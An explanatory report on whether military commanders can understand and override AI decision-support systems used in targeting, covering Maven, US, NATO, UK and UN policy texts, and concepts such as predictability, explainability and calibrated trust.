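# Can military commanders understand and override AI decision-support systems?

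## What are AI decision-support systems, and what do commanders do with them?

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gathers, analyses or ranks information and makes recommendations that a person may accept or reject. Hospitals and airlines rely on such systems, as do armed forces, which use them for tasks ranging from scheduling repairs to choosing what to bomb. Military versions have existed for decades, but over the past ten years developers have begun to build them around artificial intelligence, meaning models that learn patterns from large collections of data. Older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. The use of these systems in targeting, which means choosing what to attack and how, causes the most concern because a wrong recommendation can kill the wrong people.

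In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide the functions of a DSS into describing, predicting and recommending. For example, a DSS might map the enemy's radars, forecast where an armoured column will be by morning, or suggest that a particular battery fire on the column. One product may perform all three functions or only some of them. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) question the word "support" because it presumes that the software helps, and they point to many cases in which the software seems to shrink the human role.

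Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A DSS may suggest a target, but a person decides whether to attack it. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a soldier therefore attacks the civilian unless something intervenes, whereas the same error by a DSS causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

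The same equipment can fall on either side of that line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile, which has a manual mode, in which a person decides to engage the target on the screen, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Newer decision-support software can also come close to the line. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that users can automate parts of Palantir's platform until the only human act left is approving a target. The software then connects the sensor that found the target to the weapon that will hit it. This is still decision support by definition, because a person approves the target.

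### The targeting cycle

US officers learn targeting as a cycle of six phases, listed in a student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A commander is the officer with legal authority over the decision to use force. Suppose a commander has orders to stop an enemy from firing missiles at a port.

The cycle begins with the end state and the commander's objectives, which define what has to stop and by when. Planning staff may run simulations at this stage to see how the enemy might respond. Blanchard and Bruun doubt that AI contributes much yet to setting these aims.

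The next step is target development and prioritisation, and software does much of this work. A model marks objects that resemble missile launchers in satellite images, and an intelligence analyst reviews the marks and keeps or discards them. Other programs compare each remaining detection with intercepted signals and older database entries for the same site, and may then rank the candidate targets. Analysts and targeting officers see these results. The United States says in its reservations to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) that its intelligence, operations and legal staff all review targets.

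In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff match weapons to targets. Software can list which aircraft or batteries can reach the target and estimate the damage each munition would do to the surroundings. Staff officers again read the output.

The fourth phase is called "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment". In American practice, as the NATO document describes it, a team in the air operations centre typically drafts a prioritised list of targets and the joint force commander approves it. The list then goes back to the centre, where staff build the attack plan and assign the work to particular forces.

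Mission planning and execution come next. Software may propose a route and munition, and track a moving launcher while the strike crew and their controllers watch. In the last phase, assessment, analysts compare before-and-after images to judge whether the strike worked. Their findings inform the next target list. In practice, the phases usually overlap and double back, and sometimes they all happen at once.

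### Operators and commanders

Most people in this sequence never decide whether to use force. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 percent of targeting. These analysts and targeting officers are the operators, who use the software directly and pass on its output. The commander gets involved in the fourth phase and receives a list that already reflects other people's judgement.

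By then a detection has changed form several times. The analyst may have seen a blurred shape with a score beside it, the targeting officer a symbol on a map, and the commander one line in a table. Some systems create these differences by design. The US platform described below, for example, can adjust its display to the user's role and security clearance. A commander with access can open the map herself, and the platform's makers want her to. But an assurance that "a human reviewed the target" doesn't specify who reviewed it or what that person saw on the screen.

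### Three kinds of software

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that debates about military AI should drop the term wherever possible, because a sound criticism of one kind of system often doesn't apply to another. Decision-support systems illustrate this problem.

The oldest kind of decision-support system combines databases and applies fixed rules. Systems of the 1970s used complex decision trees, and much current software is similar. A rule-based program always returns the same output for the same input, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Outsiders cannot always tell whether a product does more than this. Ukrainian gunners use programs that send a target's coordinates from a scout's tablet to the nearest battery, and Nadibaidze and colleagues note that some experts call such tools "traditional software". When a rule-based program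 is wrong, the cause is usually an outdated entry or a rule that doesn't fit the case. An engineer can find the fault by reading the rules and data, but an officer who sees only the finished map cannot, unless the display shows how old each entry is.

A trained classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples to sort new images or records into the same categories, without anyone writing down what a launcher looks like. It tends to fail when the surroundings differ from those in its training data. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from overhead images of Houston. That model might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. People don't always notice the drop in quality. Classifiers can also sort people. Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly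 scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan on how closely their calls and travel resembled those of terrorist couriers. An analyst can check a supposed launcher by looking at the image, but has no comparable image for checking whether someone is a courier.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write summaries, draft plans, lists and other text in answer to typed requests. The user decides what the task is, and Probasco and colleagues see this as a problem. Testers can check a tool that works out what a sniper could see from a given spot, because everyone agrees on what it is for. Early demonstrations of military language-model products show something closer to an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a remote vehicle. Without firm limits, operators will probably use such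 a product for jobs it was never tested on. The conversational interface makes this more tempting because it encourages them to think of the software as a companion.

A single product may contain all of these. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, from the US data company Palantir, as a platform with vision models that track objects, alerts triggered by rules the user sets, and a window for questions in plain English. An officer reading an item on such a platform may not know which kind of software produced it, and so may not know which kind of mistake to look for.

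### The Maven Smart System

Palantir also builds the best-documented military DSS, the US Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 so that computers could sift the drone video analysts had been watching themselves. By 2019 there were more than four million hours of it. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew after its employees protested in 2018, and Palantir took its place.

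Maven's inputs now include satellite and drone imagery, radar and intercepted communications. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Industry sources say the number has risen significantly since. Maven shows all of this on one map. Vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets, and blue boxes mark places that forces must not strike. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, has said that the same work used to take eight or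 nine systems, and people moved detections between them by hand.

In late 2024, Palantir added language models to the platform, starting with Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that users can now generate lists of targets by category, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over the limits the company sets on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and has turned to other suppliers. When the model is replaced, the operator's screen can stay the same even though the system no longer behaves as the operator has learned to expect.

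Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number of Maven users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, with the war against Iran driving much of the demand.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the source of an often-repeated claim that about 20 people using Maven can do what took more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through a series of exercises named Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team drew on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, on press reports and contract records, and on a visit to one development exercise in June 2023. She writes that the corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, reputedly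 the most efficient in US military history, with roughly 20 people in its own cell, while the earlier one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

Probasco's comparison counts people and includes no measure of speed or accuracy. The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell was fighting a war, while the exercises end with live fire at practice targets. The two counts may also cover different groups, because the 20 sat in the cell itself, while the 2,000 are staff who served the other cell in some way. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time that accurate targeting takes, but Probasco's comparison is of staff numbers.

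Still, a large saving of labour is plausible. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls that before such software, staff spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If that is roughly right, most of the 2,000 staff no longer needed were collating data, and little is lost by automating that. But some of them presumably also checked other people's work. CSIS maintains that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but the figures it gives are for speed and staffing, not error rates.

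Army leaders want to go further and reach a thousand decisions an hour, each one to choose or dismiss a target. If 20 people split those decisions evenly and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### What the law asks, and what the screen supplies

Legal duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, however much the software contributes. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, has three rules that matter most here.

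The principle of distinction requires commanders to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The commander makes this judgement before the strike, based on the information available at the time.

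The principle of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

All these judgements depend on facts, such as whether the building is a barracks, how many people live next door, and whether the launcher is still there. Commanders increasingly get these facts from a DSS. The commander still makes the decision, but the system shapes what the commander sees well before it recommends anything. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system that ranks targets influences which ones its user notices. A commander can reject a strike that the software proposes, but would find it much harder to notice that a clinic is missing from the map.

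## Which rules say that commanders must understand these systems?

Most of the rules are policies that governments have written for their own forces. These policies call for somebody to understand military AI, but few of them name the commander.

### American policy

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, adopted five ethical principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to every military use of AI, including DSSs.

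The "traceable" principle requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. The technology's methods and data sources must also be open to audit. The "governable" principle requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

Neither principle helps the officer who approves a target list much. "Relevant personnel" could mean the engineers in the programme office, so the Pentagon could comply even if the commander knew almost nothing about the software. Deactivation is also more useful for a drone than for a system that gives advice. Switching off a DSS prevents further bad recommendations, but it doesn't help anyone spot one that is already on the list.

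*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It also calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic testing, and established training and doctrine. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", show the system's status, and give clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The directive does not specify how much commanders must understand to judge well.

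The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but it counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its software finds and ranks targets for an operator to choose from. It therefore covers advice built into a weapon, but apparently not a separate platform such as Maven. According to a Department of Defense release on the 2023 revision, weapons that contain AI must also be consistent with the 2020 principles. The directive does not extend that requirement to advisory systems that are separate from weapons.

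In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which aims at an "AI-first" force. The strategy repealed neither the 2020 principles nor Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon's website for directives still carries the directive's 2023 text. But it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfect AI, and lists testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. It also sets up a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles and the directive are both departmental policy, so the team may well be able to waive their requirements.

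### NATO, Britain and the Political Declaration

NATO adopted six principles with its first AI strategy in October 2021 and kept them when it revised the strategy in 2024. One calls for AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent" but doesn't specify to whom. The governability principle closely follows the American wording and adds "appropriate human-machine interaction". These are political commitments, and each member applies them to its own forces.

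*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the British Ministry of Defence's policy, requires that AI systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and that designers build in ways to understand them. Under the policy, the understanding required depends on the person's role and on the system, but it may include the system's limitations, the settings in which nobody should use it, how well it performs and how it can fail. An officer could turn that list into questions to ask before relying on a DSS.

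The ministry also acknowledges that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. In those cases it asks for an audit of the system or its outputs that satisfies the people formally accountable for the system. That is realistic, but it makes the standard depend on how easily those people are satisfied. Since November 2024, defence organisations have had to follow an internal directive, JSP 936, on how to put the principles into practice.

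The United States also led the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Fifty-four states had endorsed it, according to *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada. The declaration explicitly includes decision-support systems among the military uses of AI. It calls on states to train the people who "use or approve the use of" these systems, so that those people "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations" and can make judgements suited to the context. The training should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants.

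Of these provisions, this one comes closest to the commander's position, but it is ambiguous. A general who authorises a headquarters to install Maven approves the use of the system, whereas a commander who signs a target list that Maven helped to produce approves a strike and may never have used the software. The drafters probably meant to include both, but an army could read the provision as covering only the general and the operators.

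Under another provision, which concerns the people who build and check the systems, states should develop military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" (quoted in Marijan). The declaration also recommends safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It is not legally binding and uses "should" throughout.

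### The United Nations texts

The UN's most detailed work concerns autonomous weapons and takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts open to all members drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

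The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) is more specific than most national policies. Under this draft, states should ensure that people understand the weapons' "capabilities and limitations" and their likely effects in different circumstances. To do this, states should test the weapons, including in realistic simulations, and train "those in the responsible chain of command and human operators". They should provide understandable interfaces and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". The people responsible for a weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack.

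The draft is loose on intervention. It says states should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in good time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. A weapon that shuts itself down after an hour would meet that condition even if nobody could recall it during that hour.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The following week its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to diplomats preparing the convention's review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the meeting, records him describing measures for a weapon's whole life, based on a requirement that its use and anticipated effects "can be understood". Austria's delegate complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the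 last minute.

The report is not binding. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye saying, before the adoption, that the elements create no new legal obligations. Türkiye said that even the paragraphs that use "must" only restate duties each state already has.

The review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draw up an international instrument. They put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. CNA's *States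 agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names Israel as another opponent and calls the agreement "watered-down".

The UN discusses decision-support systems in a separate process from autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to such AI throughout its life cycle, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges among states. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and the 2024 text sets no standard for what a commander or operator should understand.

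| Text | Who should understand | What, and how much | Ability to intervene | Covers advice? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI principles (2020) | "Relevant personnel" | The technology, its development and operation; "appropriate" | Disengage or deactivate | Yes | Departmental policy |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Trained operators; commanders must be able to exercise judgement | The interface; "readily understandable" | Procedures for turning functions off | Only inside a weapon | Binds the US department |
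| NATO principles (2021) | Not specified | AI applications; "appropriately" | Steps such as deactivation | Yes | Political commitment |
| UK policy (2022) | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and outputs; "appropriately", varying by role | Defined means of human control | Yes | Ministry policy, with a mandatory internal directive |
| Political Declaration (2023) | People who use AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations; "sufficiently" | Recommended | Yes, by name | Not binding |
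| UN expert group's draft (2025) | Chain of command and operators | Capabilities, limitations and effects; no level given | Deactivation or self-destruction | Generally not | Final report of September 2026 replaced it; not binding |
| General Assembly resolution (2024) | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Not binding |

### Detailed rules for weapons, general ones for advice

Four of the national and allied texts in the table apply to a DSS, but each has only a short passage on understanding the system. The more practical requirements, such as realistic testing, readable interfaces and limits on where and how long a system operates, mostly appear in Directive 3000.09 and the UN drafts, which are about weapons. Diplomats have concentrated on weapons that attack without a human decision. With a DSS, a person makes the decision, and the drafters seem to have relied on that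 person as the safeguard.

The UN group's definition could still cover some decision-support software. Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! post *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines the wording adopted in September. It now defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by an operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the data.

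Sari argues that "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors and weapons, a sensor may record an object, an analysis program may process the recording, and a weapon may act on the result. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition could make an analysis program part of a weapon system merely because it can send data to one. States might then have to give the program the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. Sari doubts that everyone intended this, and the chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old one.

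Software that only advises people would remain outside the definition, because a person has to intervene before anything happens. But the chair also told delegates, according to the United Nations transcript, that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", regardless of what its designers intended. If a version of Palantir's platform could skip human approval of targets, the platform and its connected weapons might count as an autonomous weapon system even while users kept the approval step switched on.

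### How much understanding is enough?

The texts all rely on undefined words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently", and leave the armed forces to decide what these require. Critics have complained about this vagueness in the American directive since its first version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 text, and the Arms Control Association pointed out that the Pentagon had again left "appropriate levels of human judgment" unexplained.

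In a 2018 working paper for the UN expert group, the United States defended this vagueness, arguing that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. A crew under missile attack has seconds to act, while a planner may have days, and the two need to know different things about their software. But if the standard varies, someone has to define it for each system and role, then check whether the officer using the system meets it. The texts require training but don't set a test of what trainees have understood.

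States discussed the same issue in Geneva in September 2026. The July draft of the expert group's report required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross listed these requirements among the parts of the text that states had to keep. It considered the rules on testing, predictability and reliability essential to meaningful human control.

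In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, several delegations wanted to know what terms such as "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" would commit them to. The British delegate said that these are widely used technical terms without distinct legal meanings. She explained that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output. That is narrower than the American principle of the same name, under which people should also understand the system. She wanted the requirement to focus on making outputs explainable "to those making decisions over the development and use of the system", which could include commanders as well as engineers.

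Australia proposed adding a qualifier such as "adequately" before the terms. Singapore supported this and noted that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking what standard of predictability the text required. A qualifier would make the text easier to accept, but it wouldn't answer the Emirates' question. Peru wanted a stricter text requiring that people "fully" understand what the weapons can and cannot do. Ukraine's delegate considered the existing wording common sense, since any responsible commander would want a reliable and predictable weapon.

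The chair's revised draft, which he presented on 3 September, added some clarification of the disputed terms and made a small change that seems to matter more. Under an earlier version, states would have to ensure that people understood the weapons. The chair changed this to ensuring that the weapons can be understood because, according to the United Nations transcript, "an understanding is difficult to ensure". His concern was reasonable, since a government can require a clear manual more easily than it can make sure people understand the system. But a state could satisfy the new wording with a well-documented system that its commanders had never studied.

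Marijan raised these questions more than a year earlier. She asked whether a commander needs to know how each node of an AI system connects to the others, whether such a deep understanding is even possible, and for which uses it would be necessary. She also asked how much an operator must understand to be clearly accountable for an action that the system assisted. She recommends that operators learn the principles behind a system's decisions and pass that knowledge on to commanders, but she does not say how much knowledge is enough. She quotes an Israeli colonel who wanted to follow and monitor the critical parts of the process, but was content not to know "what every 'neuron' is doing". Another officer might set a different threshold, and the texts contain no standard for judging either of them wrong.

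### Transparent to whom?

Governments often promise "transparency" in this field, but Marijan shows that they mean different things by it. Internal transparency lets a force's own people find out how a system works, so that commanders understand it and can step in when it errs. External transparency gives information to outsiders such as other governments, independent auditors or the public. The Political Declaration asks for the internal kind when it calls for documentation for "relevant defense personnel". Militaries accept internal transparency more readily because it reveals nothing to an enemy.

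States have good reason to keep details of how a system works secret. An adversary could use these details to corrupt the system's data or interfere with its operation, and states fear losing a technical advantage. In September, Türkiye insisted that the UN group's report must not oblige states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology.

If an army declares that its commanders sufficiently understand their targeting software, other governments and the public cannot check the claim. Marijan gives the example of Gaza, where Israel denied that its AI systems select targets autonomously but released little information about how they work, and the denial did not reassure critics.

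She thinks full outside audits of military systems are unlikely, and looks for a more limited option. States have previously disclosed how many missiles and bombers they have for delivering nuclear weapons, without publishing the designs. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute suggested in 2015 that CCW members exchange information about their procedures for deploying weapons and the kind of human control each system has. Canada and Portugal lead a working group under the Political Declaration whose task is to develop common practices on accountability and transparency among the states that endorsed the declaration.

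## What do "understandability" and "predictability" mean?

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, paired these two words long before diplomats argued over them. *Designing for situation awareness* (Endsley, Bolté and Jones, 2003), a textbook on designing technology around its users, defined a system's transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". Transparency in this sense concerns what a machine's user can grasp, not how much a government publishes.

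The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a scientific committee for the Air Force Research Laboratory, uses the same definition and explains both parts. Understandability covers why a system behaves as it does, what its capabilities and limits are, whether it can handle the present situation, and how it might err. Predictability covers what the system will do, what will probably follow, whether it will cope with upcoming situations, and how uncertain these forecasts are. An officer could know most of this without any knowledge of neural networks.

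### Situation awareness

Transparency matters to these researchers because it supports situation awareness, which Mica Endsley defined in 1988 as having three levels: perceiving what is around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. The commander who has to stop missile attacks on a port, for example, perceives a yellow box on the map, comprehends that it marks a loaded launcher, and projects that the crew will drive away within the hour.

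When software supplies the picture, a commander needs the same three levels of awareness about the software: perception, comprehension and projection. She has to see that the box marking a possible launcher comes from a satellite image taken at dawn, understand that the model judges by shape and cannot tell a launcher from a good decoy, and anticipate that it will do worse once the afternoon cloud comes in. Understandability mainly helps with comprehension and predictability with projection. Neither helps much if the display omits a basic fact, such as the age of the image.

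Each level has its own uncertainty. The National Academies separate doubt about the data, about what the data mean, about what will happen next, and about whether the chosen action will work. A single score can make these hard to tell apart. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC's observations on a report about military DSSs by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, gives a hypothetical example in which software identifies a threatening enemy tank with 85 percent confidence and recommends long-range artillery. The 85 percent covers only what the vehicle is, not whether it will still be there when the shells land or whether artillery is the best choice, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a score for the whole recommendation.

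The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted how well people performed, some of them in military operations and aviation. That count leaves out any studies that looked for a link and found none. A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which the committee also describes, is more telling. Participants had to decide when to follow an automated agent's advice. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display raised correct acceptances by 11 percent and correct rejections by 12 percent. Adding information about uncertainty raised correct acceptances by only another 2 percent, but correct rejections by another 14 percent. The uncertainty information thus helped people mainly to turn down bad advice, as a commander must do when overriding a system. Other studies of uncertainty information have had mixed results, and the committee wanted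 more research on what is worth showing in real time.

### Mental models

A mental model is more stable than situation awareness, which can change by the minute. It is the user's working picture of what a system can do and what it does and does not check, and it comes from training and experience. For example, an analyst who knows that a classifier was trained on images of desert has good reason to doubt its result when she notices snow in today's image. A colleague without that mental model might see the same snow and not question the result.

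A commander's mental model of the software can also be wrong without anything on the screen correcting it. If a map shows protected sites in blue, a commander might assume that the software removes any target close to one. If the software only displays the sites and leaves staff to compare them with the targets, the commander may approve a strike in the mistaken belief that the target's distance from protected sites has been checked.

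Even a good mental model goes out of date. In the slides of a conference talk, *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) pointed out that developers may update a learning system every month, week or even day, so organisations "can't just train once and be done". Zhang (2026) sees a further difficulty with agentic AI, which pursues open-ended plans by itself. Its plans and priorities can shift during a task, so a team that understood the system at the start may have lost track of it by the end.

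Situation awareness is easier to measure than a team's shared mental model. Researchers can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask participants what is happening and what will happen next. The National Academies consider the measures of situation awareness well developed. An army that wanted to test whether its commanders understand a system could start with this method, for instance by asking officers in an exercise how old the imagery used to identify a target is.

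### Predicting the software and predicting the strike

The terms "understandability" and "predictability" had spread through the UN's weapons talks by 2020, but *Mystery Machines* (2020), an announcement from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted "significant ambiguity" about what they meant. It introduced a study meant to clear this up, Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020). The study's most useful distinction is between how predictable a system's technical performance is and how predictable its effects are in a real operation. Software may perform in the field exactly as it did in testing and still have consequences that nobody foresaw.

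The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) makes a similar distinction for autonomous weapons. It uses "predictability" in a narrow sense, knowing the process by which a weapon works, and a broad sense, knowing the outcome. An anti-personnel landmine is predictable only in the narrow sense. It explodes when anything over a certain weight presses on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when. Knowing a process is very close to understanding it, however, so the ICRC's narrow sense separates prediction from understanding less clearly than Holland Michel's distinction does.

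With a DSS, a person decides whether and how to act on the output. If a classifier finds 95 of every 100 launchers in tests and does just as well in the war, its technical performance is predictable. But the effects of a particular detection still depend on whether the analyst keeps it, whether the commander approves the strike, whether the launcher moves, and who has entered the street since the satellite passed. The proportionality rule requires a forecast of these effects, including harm to civilians nearby, which the classifier's test score does not measure.

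*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate "validity indicators", such as performance and safety, for anything from a single query to the whole future of AI. For a commander using a program that lists sites, this means anticipating whether a particular list is likely to be right, which she can do without knowing what will be on it. That is a more sensible aim than predicting the exact list, because if she already knew which sites would be on it, she wouldn't need the program.

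According to the ICRC, a system's predictability depends on its software, its environment, how it interacts with that environment, and how complex its task is. Limits on a weapon's use therefore make it more predictable. An army could similarly limit a DSS by switching off target recognition for regions or types of target it hasn't been tested on.

### Explainability, interpretability, reliability and trust

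Explainability is the extent to which a system, or a tool applied to it, can give reasons for a particular output. The National Academies describe it as backward-looking because the reasons usually come after the system has produced its recommendation. Understandability is broader because it includes knowing how the system might fail next time. It also depends on the person, since someone can read a complete and accurate explanation and still not understand the system.

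*Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023), a theoretical article on explainable AI, separates comprehension from "enabledness", the ability to act on what one has understood. A commander who can repeat why the software flagged a building, but does not know how to check it, has comprehension without enabledness, so she could not override the system on good grounds.

Interpretability is the hardest of these terms to define. Many computer scientists reserve it for models whose workings a person can follow directly, such as a short decision tree. Marijan describes it as the operators' grasp of how a model functions and why it reaches certain decisions. He describes explainability as a sufficient technical account that leaves out the individual calculations, so the two descriptions overlap considerably. Under either definition of interpretability, a model can be interpretable to its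 engineers but not to a particular officer, for instance because its rules use signals-intelligence codes that she never learned.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) lists unpredictability and lack of explainability as separate problems. Unpredictability makes a system hard to test, because small changes in input may drastically change the output and testers cannot try every condition. Without explanations, engineers struggle to diagnose failures, and commanders may be reluctant to rely on the system.

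Reliability is how consistently a system works without failing. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) points out that an unreliable system can still be predictable, because people may be able to foresee its failures. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts two errors. If tests reveal that a targeting camera might mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that mistake. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for people, and this never came up in testing, they have no reason to suspect an error until the shooting is over. The camera might therefore be safer to use than the sensor even if it makes more errors.

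Trust is a user's attitude, and it can be unrelated to the quality of the system. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) notes that people have both over-trusted and under-trusted military automation, depending on how it was presented and what feedback it gave them. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations led people to rely on a system too much, even when the explanations added no meaningful information. The aim is therefore calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how often the system is right in the current conditions, so increasing trust helps only when users trust the system too little.

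### Predictable, understood, both or neither

If understandability and predictability are separate, it should be possible to have either one without the other. A sniffer dog, for example, is predictable but not understood. Its handler knows from long practice when it will find explosives and when it is too tired to, but cannot explain how it recognises the smell. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) recommends a "humans-as-handlers" approach to opaque military AI, in which trust comes from training and use. It argues that many existing systems may never become transparent, and that they can remain just as opaque in practice even when explanations are added.

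Software can be predictable without being understandable. Analysts who have used a classifier over the same valley for a year may know that it finds launchers in the open and misses them under netting, without knowing which features it relies on. This may be enough for routine work. But if the model has learned to recognise the tyre tracks that launchers leave in soft ground, it will stop detecting launchers when the enemy moves onto paved roads, and the analysts' experience will not have prepared them for this.

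Article 36, a campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, argues in a podcast that users can't predict what a system will do if they don't understand it well enough. The valley example suggests that this claim is too strong for familiar conditions but about right for new ones.

The landmine is the reverse case, since people understand how it works but cannot predict its effects. A DSS can be like this too. A program might, for example, rank buildings by the number of radio calls intercepted from each in the past hour. A clerk could apply the rule by hand, but nobody can say which building will rank first tomorrow, because that depends on who calls whom, and an enemy who learns the rule might put a radio in a school. A commander who understands the program can see why the school is at the top of the list and reject it. Understanding the program helps her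 judge an output she has received, while being able to predict its outputs would have helped her decide beforehand whether to use it for this job.

A rule-based program, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range, is both predictable and understandable. But the ICRC notes that fixed rules are of limited use for complex assessments, where some variables are unknown and programmers cannot encode them. A program can also have both qualities and still give a wrong answer. If someone enters yesterday's fuel figure, the range program will work as expected but produce the wrong range.

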